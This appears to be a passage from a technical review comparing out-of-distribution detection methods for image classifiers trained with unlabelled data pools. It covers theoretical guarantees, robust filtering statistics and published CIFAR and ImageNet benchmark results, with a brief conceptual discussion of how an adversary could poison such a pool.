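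For that last case, they propose adding a few artificial points to the pool, drawn evenly from the whole input space. If the pool has no OOD inputs, the detector learns to separate ID data from the artificial points, which amounts to rejecting inputs from regions where ID data is sparse. If the pool has many OOD inputs, they outweigh the artificial points. On the heart data with π = 0, adding as many artificial points as there were pool records raised AUROC from 50.6% to 75.9%. This would probably help less with photographs, since evenly drawn pixels look like static, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that noise was a poor substitute for real outliers.

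### A guarantee for developers who can limit π

An upper limit on π from outside the pool is enough to control the outlier error. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, start from any detector score and choose its threshold to catch a required share of OOD inputs. In the notation used for WOODS, their estimate of the share of OOD inputs missed is

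M = [A − (1 − π)(1 − F)] / π.

Suppose π = 0.1 and a threshold accepts 80% of ID inputs and 72.5% of the pool. Then M = (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.1 = 5%. The method computes M at every candidate threshold and, among those that meet the target, picks the one with the fewest false alarms. With a poor detector, the chosen threshold still meets the target but raises more false alarms.

As with WOODS, dividing by π magnifies small errors in A. To guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate exceeds the estimate by at most five percentage points, the theorem asks for these sample sizes from both the ID data and the pool:

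| π | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 34.6 million |

The required sample size grows roughly as 1/π². Liu and colleagues found the theorem quite pessimistic. In a simulation with π = 0.1, 10,000 inputs in each sample and a target of 98%, the method caught 97.5% of OOD inputs on average. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of ID inputs, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. With π = 0.01 and 100 inputs in each sample, it caught 71% of OOD inputs.

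Overestimating π preserves the guarantee, provided that the detector generally gives OOD inputs more anomalous scores than ID inputs, but it can cause many more false alarms. If the developer in the example above enters 0.11 instead of 0.10, the estimated miss rate rises from 5% to 11.8%, and the method has to reject more inputs to lower that estimate. On six benchmark datasets, overestimates of at most 0.01 raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points, while the detection rate rose by no more than 5.

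Liu and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to estimate a tight upper limit on π from the data. Blanchard and colleagues' impossibility result means that any such method must assume something about the distributions. The obvious alternative is to inspect part of the pool by hand. If an expert checks 500 random inputs and finds 50 that are OOD, π is below about 0.12 with 95% confidence. If π is really 0.10, that limit is a larger overestimate than any in the benchmark experiments. Inspection also wouldn't work for the symptomless plants, because no expert could spot them.

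The developer could add the guarantee to SAL or Medix as a last step, but would need a second pool, because a detector's scores on its training inputs are not representative of its scores on new ones.

### Learning from ID data alone

Most theorems on whether OOD detection is possible concern a learner with no pool. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when an algorithm trained only on labelled ID data can approach the lowest achievable error for every OOD distribution in a given family and every share of OOD inputs at test time.

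When ID and OOD data overlap, no algorithm trained only on ID data can get close to the lowest possible error for every share of OOD inputs. Suppose half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs fall in a region where the two look identical, and the rest are easy to separate. If 10% of test inputs are OOD, accepting everything in the region as ID gives an error of 5%, and rejecting it all gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, accepting gives 45% and rejecting gives 5%. The better choice depends on the OOD share, which the algorithm cannot estimate from ID data.

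Fang and colleagues prove that even after the overlap is removed, learning can remain impossible for classifiers of limited flexibility, including ordinary neural networks of fixed size. A finite ID sample leaves gaps, and an unseen OOD distribution could occupy any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning is still impossible in general, even if any classifier is allowed and the required sample size can depend on the distributions.

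They also show that if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ID input, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a labelled example and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the labelled set grows. Helicopters might be that far from the ID inputs in a good feature space. Near-OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, leave little room for such a gap.

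None of this contradicts the favourable result for pools. A pool contains a sample of the OOD inputs, so the learner need not work for every possible P_out. Blanchard and colleagues also fix the share of rejected ID inputs in advance, which removes the dependence on how common OOD inputs are. Overlap then limits the best detector's performance but does not prevent a learner from approaching that performance.

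The impossibility results apply again once the test inputs stop resembling the pool's OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, covers AUROC, which does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. Overlap is still a problem under this metric, because different OOD distributions can require different rankings. If helicopters resemble some of the car images and horses resemble some of the pedestrian images, the best ranking for helicopters puts those cars near the bottom, and the best ranking for horses puts those pedestrians there. A detector can learn the first ranking from a pool whose OOD inputs are helicopters, but that pool provides no information about the second.

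### Medians and spectral filters in many dimensions

The density argument concerns the information a pool contains, but it does not establish how much of that information a particular statistic can extract. For the element-wise median, the amount depends on the number of coordinates.

Suppose that gradients have d = 2,048 coordinates, the width of the last feature layer in the common image network ResNet-50, and that the coordinates of ID gradients are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the pool is OOD and lies far out on the same side in every coordinate, each coordinate's median moves to the 56th percentile of the ID values, a shift of 0.14. Across all coordinates, these small shifts add up to a distance of 0.14 · √2048 ≈ 6.3. In general, the worst-case error grows like π√d, where π is the OOD fraction of the pool, and more data doesn't reduce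 it.

OOD inputs usually do less damage when nobody has arranged them to cause it. The median moves by about 4.0 if they differ from ID inputs by one standard deviation in every coordinate, but by at most 0.44 if they differ in only ten coordinates, however large the difference.

Spectral filters avoid the growth with d by working with directions instead of coordinates. They find the direction in which the data vary most, compare that variance with what clean data should have, remove the points that project furthest along it, and repeat. This works because a minority of points cannot move the mean far without greatly increasing the variance. To move it by 6.3, a tenth of the points must lie about 63 units away, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to roughly 360. The remaining error is on the order of π√log(1/π) for normally distributed data, or √π if the only assumption is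 bounded variance. For π = 0.1 these are about 0.15 and 0.32, times a constant, regardless of d. Reaching that level takes a lot of data, since ordinary sampling error with 10,000 inputs is √(2048/10,000) ≈ 0.45.

Sever, an algorithm for training models on contaminated data, applies this full procedure to training gradients. SAL uses a related method, scoring each pool input by its squared projection onto the top singular vector, but it does so in a single pass and doesn't check whether the variance is abnormal, so the guarantee for repeated filtering doesn't apply to it. Real gradients are also much less regular than those in this example. Difficult ID images also increase the variance in some directions, and a filter designed for equal variance in every direction would remove them.

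Medix benefits partly from a median that moves, because it detects contamination by the distance between the pool's median and the reference gradient. Abbas and colleagues compared the element-wise median with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually added images of house numbers. The filter removed a much higher proportion of the house numbers when it used the element-wise median, which they attribute to its greater sensitivity to shifts in the distribution. This sensitivity is a sensible reason to prefer the element-wise median, but it is nearly the opposite of robustness. The comparison also used only one easy pair of datasets, so it is weak evidence about OOD inputs whose gradients barely move the median.

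In the example, the worst-case shift reaches 44 at π = 0.4 and has no limit at π = 0.5. Any estimate of the centre that uses only the pool must fail at π = 0.5, because if half the points cluster around one value and half around another, swapping the names "ID" and "OOD" leaves the data unchanged, and no calculation can pick the right cluster. Labelled ID data remove this ambiguity. The breakdown at one half is a limitation of the median rather than of the detection problem, since a classifier that separates ID data from the pool works at π = 0.5 and gets an even clearer contrast at π = 0.9.

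### Deliberately placed inputs

SAL and Medix both describe the pool with the mixture formula, which treats its inputs as random draws. But anyone who can send inputs to a deployed system can influence its pool, and may choose those inputs with the filter in mind.

Randomly drawn OOD inputs approach the median's worst case only by coincidence, because they would have to push nearly every coordinate in a consistent direction. An attacker can choose inputs that do this while keeping each one unremarkable by itself. Researchers in robust statistics therefore often assume an adversary who sees the clean data before choosing the bad points. The guarantees for spectral filters hold under that assumption if the fraction of bad points is small and the clean data have bounded variance.

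An attacker can still mislead the detector even when the estimate of the centre is protected. They can deliberately create the helicopters-and-horses problem by putting one kind of input in the pool and using another later. They can also fill the pool with ordinary inputs of one kind, which raises the pool-to-ID ratio for that kind and trains the detector to reject legitimate users' inputs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues restrict their guarantee to OOD inputs from a well-defined distribution, and write that adversarial settings need a different form of safety guarantee.

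## Results on simulated mixtures

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed a test protocol for WOODS, and the papers on SAL, Medix and LoD follow it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images. The experimenter trains the classifier on half of them and strips the labels from the other 25,000, which become the ID part of the pool. The OOD part comes from one of five collections: SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), Textures (surfaces and patterns), and cropped and resized versions of LSUN (scenes). About 70% of the chosen collection goes into the pool and the rest is for testing, except that SVHN has its own test set.

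The experimenter then trains a new detector for the next collection, so a detector tested on house numbers has learned from a pool in which every OOD image is a house number. The average FPR95 is taken over five detectors, each tested on only one of the five OOD collections.

Most of the experiments use a small network, a 40-layer Wide ResNet. In their second stage, SAL, Medix and LoD add one linear layer to the trained classifier and fine-tune the network for 100 epochs. The SAL and Medix experiments give detection ten times as much weight as classification.

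The OOD collections differ in size, which makes some values of π, the share of OOD images in the pool, harder to reach. Textures has 5,640 images, of which about 3,900 are available for the pool. That is enough for π = 0.1, but at π = 0.5 a pool with all 25,000 ID images would need 25,000 texture images, so the experimenter has to repeat images or use fewer ID ones.

### Average scores

These are the published FPR95 averages, in percent (lower is better). Outlier Exposure here means training the classifier to be uncertain on the whole pool, including the ID images.

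| Method | CIFAR-100, π = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, π = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, π = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 18.89 | 14.26 | 7.38 | 6.16 |
| WOODS | 7.80 | 6.74 | 3.77 | 3.40 |
| SAL | 1.88 | 1.40 | 0.71 | – |
| Medix | – | 5.42 | – | 0.80 |
| LoD | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.48 | – |

Du and colleagues also tested ten detectors that learn from ID data alone. On CIFAR-100, the best average was 42.81%, from ASH, which prunes the network's activations. On CIFAR-10, the best was 10.30%, from KNN+, which measures the distance to the nearest training images. Every method in the table does better, but the ID-only detectors were not trained on any images from the collection they were tested on.

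Places365 accounts for 88% of the gap between the average acceptance rates of SAL and WOODS at π = 0.1 on CIFAR-100. WOODS accepts 29.58% of the Places365 images and SAL accepts 3.53%. On SVHN and both versions of LSUN, neither method accepts more than 0.12% of the images and LoD accepts none, so these three collections are no longer useful for comparing good methods.

SAL and LoD perform similarly even on the harder collections. Their largest difference at π = 0.1 is on Textures, where SAL wrongly accepts 5.73% of the test images and LoD 4.79%. The test set has about 1,700 images, so LoD correctly rejects about 16 more. The difference of 0.94 points is larger than the variation of ±0.34 points that Du and colleagues report for SAL, but it's a weak reason to choose one method over the other.

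Geng and colleagues point out that this protocol makes detection easier because the ID and OOD images come from different datasets. For example, CIFAR-100 and Places365 both include castles, bridges, forests and mountains. A detector that rejected only images of classes missing from CIFAR-100 should accept a Places365 photograph of a castle. SAL rejects 96% of the Places365 test images, so it has probably learned in part to tell the two datasets apart, perhaps by differences in how the images were cropped and shrunk.

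Geng and colleagues therefore also split single datasets into ID and OOD classes, and ran the other methods' code themselves. LoD's average FPR95 was 13.41% at π = 0.1, compared with 19.18% for SAL and 37.86% for WOODS. The methods rank in the same order as before, but their scores are much worse.

Du and colleagues compared SAL with STEP and TSL, the two methods for small labelled sets, under TSL's protocol. None of the three methods accepted any of the cropped LSUN images. Of the resized images, SAL accepted 0.58%, TSL 1.76% and STEP 9.81%. Lan and colleagues claim that C-WOE, which weights pool inputs instead of filtering them, outperforms the state of the art on real-world benchmarks and simulated datasets.

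The filtering methods lose a little classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at π = 0.1, SAL classifies 93.65% of ID images correctly and LoD 94.06%, compared with 94.84% for ordinary training. The second stage, which weights detection heavily, is a more likely cause than the smaller training set, which is Du and colleagues' explanation. They trained SAL on 25,000 labelled images and the ID-only methods on all 50,000, but WOODS, trained on the same 25,000 as SAL, still reached 94.84%.

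### SAL and Medix side by side

Medix takes its second stage from SAL, so SAL is the obvious method to compare it with. Abbas and colleagues leave SAL out of their tables. Their CIFAR-100 scores for WOODS and Outlier Exposure, however, match to the last digit the ones that Du and colleagues had published for π = 0.5, and Du and colleagues published SAL's scores alongside them. The missing column can be filled in:

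| OOD collection (CIFAR-100, π = 0.5) | WOODS | SAL | Medix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Places365 | 21.87 | 1.27 | 15.99 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| LSUN, resized | 1.24 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 9.95 | 5.64 | 8.02 |

SAL is ahead on all five. The difference on Places365 is 14.7 points, and Abbas and colleagues report a variation of only ±0.66 for Medix there. (Medix's five scores average 5.03%, not the 5.42% that they print. The correction would not change the order.)

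This comparison is still imperfect because nobody ran the two methods on the same pools. Abbas and colleagues average over five runs, while Du and colleagues average their main results over ten. The pools may also differ in size. Abbas and colleagues used about 15,000 unlabelled images per pair of datasets to time Medix's filter, but in their best run on SVHN, the filter removes 20,000 images per round, which requires a larger pool. On CIFAR-10, the published scores are 0.71% for SAL at a contamination share of π = 0.1 and 0.80% for Medix at π = 0.5. These scores are too close to support any conclusion, and the contamination shares differ.

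None of these problems seems large enough to explain a twelvefold difference on Places365. SAL is probably more accurate than Medix under this protocol, and the comparison contradicts the claim that Medix outperforms existing methods "across the board".

### Larger networks and ImageNet

Medix did much better on Places365 with a larger network. With ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 4.13% on Places365 and 1.36% on Textures. WOODS got worse, at 47.85% and 11.93%. Abbas and colleagues ran WOODS themselves here, and its constraints and penalties need careful tuning. Its poor score on Places365 may therefore be due more to the settings than to the method.

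Network size does not fully explain the difference between Medix and SAL. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues used a ResNet-34 that other researchers had trained, and Medix accepted 24.52% of the Places365 images. With a ResNet-34 trained by Du and colleagues, SAL accepted 2.98% at π = 0.1. SAL's average acceptance rate over the five collections was 5.13% with ResNet-18 and 1.61% with ResNet-34.

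Abbas and colleagues also used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as ID data, with full-sized images and a ResNet-50. This is the test closest in scale to a practical classifier. Medix and WOODS both separated house numbers from the ID images almost perfectly. On Textures, WOODS, which has no filter, did better than Medix, with an FPR95 of 5.43% compared with 7.53%.

### Replacing the filter

To test whether the choice of filter matters, Du and colleagues replaced theirs with GradNorm and kept the second stage the same. GradNorm, a score from Huang, Geng and Li, measures the length of the gradient towards a uniform output. The resulting detector was worse, with average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rising from 1.88% to 23.84%.

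GradNorm works almost as well as SAL's own score on SVHN (1.08%) and cropped LSUN (0.51%), but it fails on Places365 (62.07%) and Textures (50.39%). On Textures, it is worse than using no filter, since Outlier Exposure on the whole pool gets 27.89%.

The experiment changes two things, and either could have caused the drop in performance. GradNorm uses a uniform target, whereas SAL uses the pseudo-label. GradNorm also measures the gradient's full length, whereas SAL measures its projection onto the top singular vector.

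Two other experiments help to separate them. In one, Du and colleagues kept the singular vector but gave the pool images random labels instead of pseudo-labels, and average FPR95 rose to 57.39%. With a hundred classes, a random label is almost always wrong, and in the last layer a wrong label produces the longest gradients on the images the classifier is most confident about. For example, labelling an image with the second class gives a first factor of 1.40 when the output is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), but 0.86 when it is the less confident (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The filter would then tend to flag easy ID images, which may explain the higher FPR95.

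In the other experiment, they averaged the squared projections onto several singular vectors. With Textures as the OOD data, the results were:

| Singular vectors | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 |
| 2 | 6.28 |
| 3 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 7.43 |
| 6 | 7.78 |

Using one singular vector works best, but using six loses only two points. Squared projections onto a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the squared length of the gradient, so each extra vector moves the score a little closer to that total. Six vectors are far from a complete set, and Du and colleagues do not test the length of the pseudo-label gradient itself as a filter. That test would show how much the singular vector helps. They found little difference between having SAL compute one singular vector per predicted class (1.88%) and a single one for the whole pool (1.73%).

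When Abbas and colleagues filtered by softmax confidence instead of the median, FPR95 rose on both house numbers and Textures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it rose from 0.16% to 35.43% on house numbers and from 8.02% to 55.54% on Textures. With CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.06% to 24.18% on house numbers and from 0.96% to 52.62% on Textures.

They attribute this to the confidence filter letting too many ID images into the candidate set, but that can't be the full explanation. At π = 0.5, half of the pool is OOD, and OOD images tend to have lower confidence, so more than half of the flagged images should be OOD. Outlier Exposure trains on the unfiltered pool, which is only half OOD, and still gets 2.86% on the same house numbers.

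Which images the filter selects may matter more than how many it selects wrongly. A confidence filter selects ID images that are hard to classify and misses OOD images that the classifier labels confidently, so the second stage learns to reject the former and accept the latter. An unfiltered pool contains more ID images, but they are ordinary ones, and it keeps all the OOD images.

The comparison of the element-wise median with the geometric median is less informative, because Abbas and colleagues report only the share of house numbers that each version of the filter flagged. A filter that flagged the entire pool would score 100% on that measure. They do not report the FPR95 of Medix with the geometric median.

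### Whether gradients add information

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the performance of gradient-based detectors comes from the features and outputs that go into the gradient, and that the gradient itself may add little.

For the last layer, the algebra is on their side. The gradient is (p − e_ŷ)hᵀ, so anyone who has the softmax output p and the feature vector h can write it down without any backpropagation. GradNorm is simpler still. It adds up the absolute values of the entries of (p − u)hᵀ, where u is the uniform distribution, and that sum equals

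(Σ_j |p_j − 1/K|) · (Σ_k |h_k|).

This is a measure of confidence multiplied by a measure of feature size. The length of a pseudo-label gradient is a similar product. Its first factor, ‖p − e_ŷ‖, lies between 1 − p_ŷ and √2 · (1 − p_ŷ), so softmax confidence determines it to within a factor of √2.

SAL's projection uses more than that. If V is the singular vector arranged as a matrix with one row per class, the projection of an uncentred last-layer gradient is

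(p − e_ŷ)ᵀ V h.

Two images with the same confidence and equally long feature vectors can get very different scores, depending on which classes share the probability and on the direction of the feature vectors. This could explain why gradient filters do much better than a confidence filter. If so, the advantage comes from combining outputs with features. SAL and Medix take their gradients from the penultimate layer, where the formula is longer, but those gradients are also a function of activations the network has already computed.

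A gradient contains nothing that the network's activations and weights do not already determine, so the dispute is about whether gradients combine that information better than the alternatives do. Testing this would require putting a filter based on features and outputs, for example one that uses the distance to the nearest training images, in front of the same second stage. Neither Du and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues report such an experiment, and the two replacements they did try, GradNorm and softmax confidence, are crude.

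A filter can do well here without per-image gradients. LoD sorts the pool by training loss, and its average FPR95 is lower than SAL's in every setting where Geng and colleagues compare the two. But LoD trains a network on the pool before filtering, whereas SAL uses a classifier that was not trained on it. LoD's advantage may come from the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show whether gradients are the best statistic to compute from a fixed classifier.

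### What the second stage adds

Du and colleagues also used SAL's filtering score directly as a detector, without training anything on the candidate outliers:

| | FPR95, score alone | FPR95, full SAL | AUROC, score alone | AUROC, full SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.89 | 0.71 | 90.74 | 99.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.58 | 1.88 | 85.45 | 99.51 |

They note that the score alone still beats most ID-only detectors on FPR95. It looks much weaker by AUROC. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is just below the 91.12% that plain softmax confidence gets. It also has an advantage over ID-only detectors, because the singular vector has to come from data that includes OOD images.

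Together, the two measures show how familiar the missed OOD images look to the score. On CIFAR-10, 16.89% of OOD images pass the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The other 83% can each outrank at most 5% of the ID images, so they account for at most 4.2 of the 9.3 points by which AUROC falls short of 100%. The missed images must account for the rest, which means that, on average, each looks more familiar than between 30% and 55% of the ID images. Like the helicopter that the classifier confidently calls a car, they look too familiar for a slightly stricter threshold to catch.

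Training a detector on the candidates removes most of these mistakes, at least for the kind of OOD image in the pool. On CIFAR-100 with Textures at π = 0.1, the filter misses 30% of the OOD images in the pool and wrongly flags 3.7% of the ID ones. The candidates from a pool of 1,000 would therefore include 70 texture images and about 33 ID images. A detector trained on such a set accepts only 5.73% of new texture images, so it must have generalised from the texture images the filter caught to many that the filter would have missed.

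For these datasets, this result answers the worry that a gradient filter would make the detector miss the classifier's confident mistakes. The result depends on the images the filter misses looking like those it catches, as they do in a collection of textures or house numbers, where every image shares a style. If the classifier was uncertain about drones but confidently labelled every helicopter as a car, the filter would pass drones to the detector but no helicopters.

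An experiment by Abbas and colleagues suggests that Medix doesn't depend on the images with the least confident predictions either. Using CIFAR-10 with resized LSUN, they discarded every pseudo-labelled image with a softmax confidence below 0.6 before filtering. This removed 15.98% of the images, and FPR95 stayed at 0.01%. If half of the images were OOD, at least two thirds of the OOD images must have remained. But with FPR95 already so close to zero, the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement.

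Du and colleagues also tried adding the pool images that the filter did not flag to the labelled ID data in the second stage. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 1.88% to 1.72%. It fell slightly on Places365 and Textures but rose from 0.07% to 1.23% on house numbers, perhaps because the filter missed some house numbers, which then counted as ID.

### Training on the whole pool

SAL and Medix would not need a filter if they had unlimited data, so the natural baseline for them is their own second stage with every pool image as a candidate. Comparing against this baseline would directly show how much the filter helps, but none of the papers on SAL, Medix and LoD includes it in its main comparisons.

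Outlier Exposure, applied to the whole pool, is the closest baseline to training a separate detection layer without filtering. At π = 0.1, nine out of ten images that it treats as outliers are ID, yet its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 18.89%, less than half that of the best ID-only detector. But it trains the classifier to give uncertain outputs on the pool images, which conflicts directly with classifying the labelled images. A separate detection layer would avoid this conflict, so the baseline probably understates how useful the unfiltered pool is.

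WOODS also trains on the whole pool, but it protects the labelled data with constraints. Its 7.80% is a fairer estimate of what is possible without a filter. The SAL tables list WOODS at 75.22% classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Katz-Samuels and colleagues report 74.79%. The row in the SAL tables may come from a different run or from their variant with a separate detection network. If it comes from the variant, it is even closer to the missing baseline.

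In these results, filtering lowers average FPR95 by at most about six points on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1 and three on CIFAR-10, with nearly all of the reduction on Places365 and Textures. Some of it may come from differences in training rather than from the filter. The pools also contain at most 25,000 ID images, so a deployed system that collects millions of images could see a smaller benefit, or none.

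### Medix's settings and its extraction error

Medix's two important settings are k, the number of images it removes in each round, and ε, the improvement below which it stops. Abbas and colleagues tried four values of each and chose those that gave the best OOD performance. Like the tuning of WOODS, this requires known OOD images, which a developer with an unlabelled pool does not have. A developer can set SAL's threshold using only the labelled ID data, by choosing a value that 95% of ID images fall below.

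Abbas and colleagues describe Medix as robust to these settings and report three combinations for CIFAR-100 with house numbers:

| ε | k | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20,000 | 0.16 |
| 0.0005 | 20,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.68 |

All three figures are very low, but WOODS, which this comparison omits, gets 0.17% on the same data. Medix beats that with only one of the three combinations. House numbers are also a poor test of sensitivity, because almost every method that uses the pool does well on them. Places365 and Textures would have been harder tests.

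The choice of k also gives the filter some information about π. If the pool has 25,000 ID images and 25,000 house numbers, the number of images removed in one round, 20,000, is close to the number of OOD images. If the pool had the same ID images but only 250 house numbers, one round with the same k would flag at least 19,750 ID images. To avoid this, the developer would need a rough idea of the contamination share, and the pool alone can't provide an upper limit on it.

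Abbas and colleagues attribute Medix's advantage over the confidence filter to its low extraction error of 12.5%. That figure comes from a simulation with points in a plane. The ID points form three round clusters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the OOD points form a fourth cluster about 18 units from the nearest of them, which is about 37 standard deviations. A straight line would separate the two groups perfectly. An error of 12.5% on such an easy problem isn't reassuring, and it is weak evidence about photographs.

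It is also unclear what the 12.5% measures. In one place, Abbas and colleagues describe it as the share of flagged points that are ID. In another, they say the filter flags 87.5% of the OOD points, which would make 12.5% the share it misses. The two shares are equal only if the filter flags as many points as there are outliers. Du and colleagues ran a similar simulation for SAL, with the outlying cluster about 16 standard deviations from the nearest ID cluster. In that simulation, 6.4% of the flagged points were ID. When they scattered the outliers around the ID clusters instead, 8.4% were.

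## Results when the pool or the test inputs change

SAL's average FPR95 of 1.88% on CIFAR-100 comes from favourable pools. One image in ten in the pool is OOD, the ID images match the training data, and the OOD images come from the same collection as the test images. A deployed system's pool may meet none of these conditions.

### The contamination share

Du and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment with Textures at contamination shares from π = 0.05 to π = 1. They report the filter's outlier error (the share of the pool's texture images that it misses) and its inlier error (the share of the pool's ID images that it flags). These two errors determine how much of the candidate set is OOD:

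π(1 − outlier error) / [π(1 − outlier error) + (1 − π) · inlier error].

The fourth column below comes from this formula, and the others are published figures.

| π | Outlier error | Inlier error | OOD share of candidates | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 52% | 5.77 | 97.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 68% | 5.73 | 98.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 81% | 5.71 | 98.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 94% | 5.64 | 99.16 |
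| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.048 | 99% | 5.88 | 99.53 |

At π = 1, the outlier error is 0.29 and FPR95 is 5.92%. The published inlier error is 0.048, which is odd because a pool with π = 1 contains no ID images. Du and colleagues may have measured inlier error on ID images outside the pool, in which case the fourth column is only approximate.

At π = 0.05, almost half of the candidate outliers are ID images, yet FPR95 is about the same as at π = 0.9. These wrong labels do little harm because the labelled ID data include similar images with the correct label. If the flagged ID images were a random sample, an ideal second-stage detector would assign an ID image a 0.33 probability of being OOD at π = 0.05 and a 0.05 probability at π = 0.5. A texture unlike anything in the ID data would get a probability near 1 in both cases. FPR95 would not change, because it depends only on how the images are ranked.

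However, the filter is more likely to flag ID images that are hard for the classifier. If it always flags the same hard 3.1% of ID images, they are 16 times as common among the candidates at π = 0.05 as in the labelled data, and the detector will learn to reject them. FPR95 can't measure this, because its threshold already allows the detector to reject 5% of ID images and the inlier error never exceeds 4.8%.

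AUROC rises from 97.1% at π = 0.05 to 99.5% at π = 0.9. The lower value at π = 0.05 is consistent with the detector rejecting difficult ID images when the candidate set is impure, although the accepted textures could also be scoring higher.

The experiment also varies the number of distinct texture images less than it varies π, because only about 3,900 are available for the pool. With all 25,000 ID images, a pool at π = 0.05 needs about 1,300 textures, of which the filter catches about 830. At π = 0.9, the filter can catch at most about 2,900 distinct textures. The number of distinct textures the detector learns from therefore rises by a factor of three or four, while π rises eighteenfold.

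Results on Places365 are much less stable. These are the FPR95 values with CIFAR-100 as ID data:

| π | SAL | WOODS | Outlier Exposure on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.21 | 32.71 | 63.63 |
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 29.58 | 60.24 |
| 0.2 | 2.80 | 29.78 | 55.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 21.87 | 40.21 |
| 0.9 | 2.79 | 11.34 | 19.78 |

SAL accepts five times as many scenes at π = 0.05 as at π = 0.5, so the flat result on Textures doesn't generalise. As the share of ID images in the pool falls, Outlier Exposure improves the most, and SAL's lead over WOODS shrinks from 26 points to 9. The shrinking lead is expected if SAL's filter helps mainly by removing ID images. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) also reports that ID images in the outlier set generally harm Outlier Exposure.

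None of these experiments goes below π = 0.05, so any figure for π = 0.01 is an extrapolation. At π = 0.01, a pool of 25,000 holds 250 OOD images. If the filter's error rates stayed the same as at π = 0.05, it would flag about 158 of them along with 767 ID images, so 17% of the candidates would be OOD. If each further halving of π changed the error rates as much as the halving from 0.1 to 0.05 did, the figure would be about 22%. If the filter caught all 250 OOD images but still flagged 767 ID images, the figure would be only 25%.

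A larger pool would give the detector more OOD examples but wouldn't change these percentages, though a stricter threshold could. If a stricter threshold flagged 0.5% of ID images and still caught 30% of OOD images, 38% of the candidates would be OOD. But a developer who doesn't know π can't tell when the stricter threshold is worth the missed OOD images. When π = 0, every candidate is an ID image, probably a difficult one, and SAL trains its detector to reject similar images.

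Abbas and colleagues used π = 0.5 by default for Medix and list no experiment that varies it. Medix is probably more sensitive than SAL to a low π because it removes a fixed number of images, k, per round. Even with the smallest k they tried, 4,000, and a pool with 25,000 ID images, at most a third of the images removed in a round can be OOD at π = 0.05, and at most 6% at π = 0.01.

### OOD inputs missing from the pool

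A detector trained on house numbers may learn little about textures. To test this, Du and colleagues filled the OOD part of the pool with the 300,000 web images that Hendrycks and colleagues collected for Outlier Exposure, then tested on the usual five collections. The table shows FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last column gives results for KNN+, the distance-based detector that uses no pool.

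| Test images | SAL, same collection in pool | SAL, web images in pool | WOODS, web images in pool | KNN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.02 | 4.94 | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| Places365 | 2.57 | 14.76 | 19.14 | 24.69 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.07 | 2.73 | 1.31 | 2.95 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.01 | 3.46 | 4.13 | 11.22 |
| Textures | 0.90 | 11.60 | 17.92 | 9.65 |
| Average | 0.71 | 7.50 | 9.64 | 10.30 |

SAL's average is ten times as high as it is with a matching pool. SAL still beats KNN+ on average, but not on SVHN or Textures, and KNN+ has a slightly higher average AUROC (97.99% against 97.47%). Most of SAL's advantage over detectors trained on ID data alone therefore came from having access to the test collection in advance.

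Some of the difficulty comes from how varied the web images are. SAL accepts 10.20% of held-out images from the same web set, a higher share than for three of the five unseen collections. Having examples of a type of OOD image in the pool helps less when the type is as broad as "pictures from the web".

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the results are far worse. Abbas and colleagues also put the 300,000 web images in the pool and tested on house numbers:

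| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 68.80 | 82.89 |
| WOODS | 69.41 | 86.76 |
| Medix | 41.29 | 87.25 |

Medix accepted only 0.16% of house numbers when the pool contained house numbers, but 41.29% with this pool. ASH, a detector that doesn't use a pool, accepted 21.36% in the same paper. The comparison somewhat favours ASH, because it is the best of ten such detectors on this test and used twice as many labelled images. Still, a developer who collected this pool and trained Medix on it could have done better by ignoring the pool and using ASH.

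Medix beats WOODS by 28 points on FPR95 but by only half a point on AUROC, and the half-point difference is within the reported variation. Medix misses fewer house numbers, but the ones it misses get scores more typical of in-distribution images, on average, than the ones WOODS misses. A somewhat stricter threshold would therefore help WOODS more than Medix.

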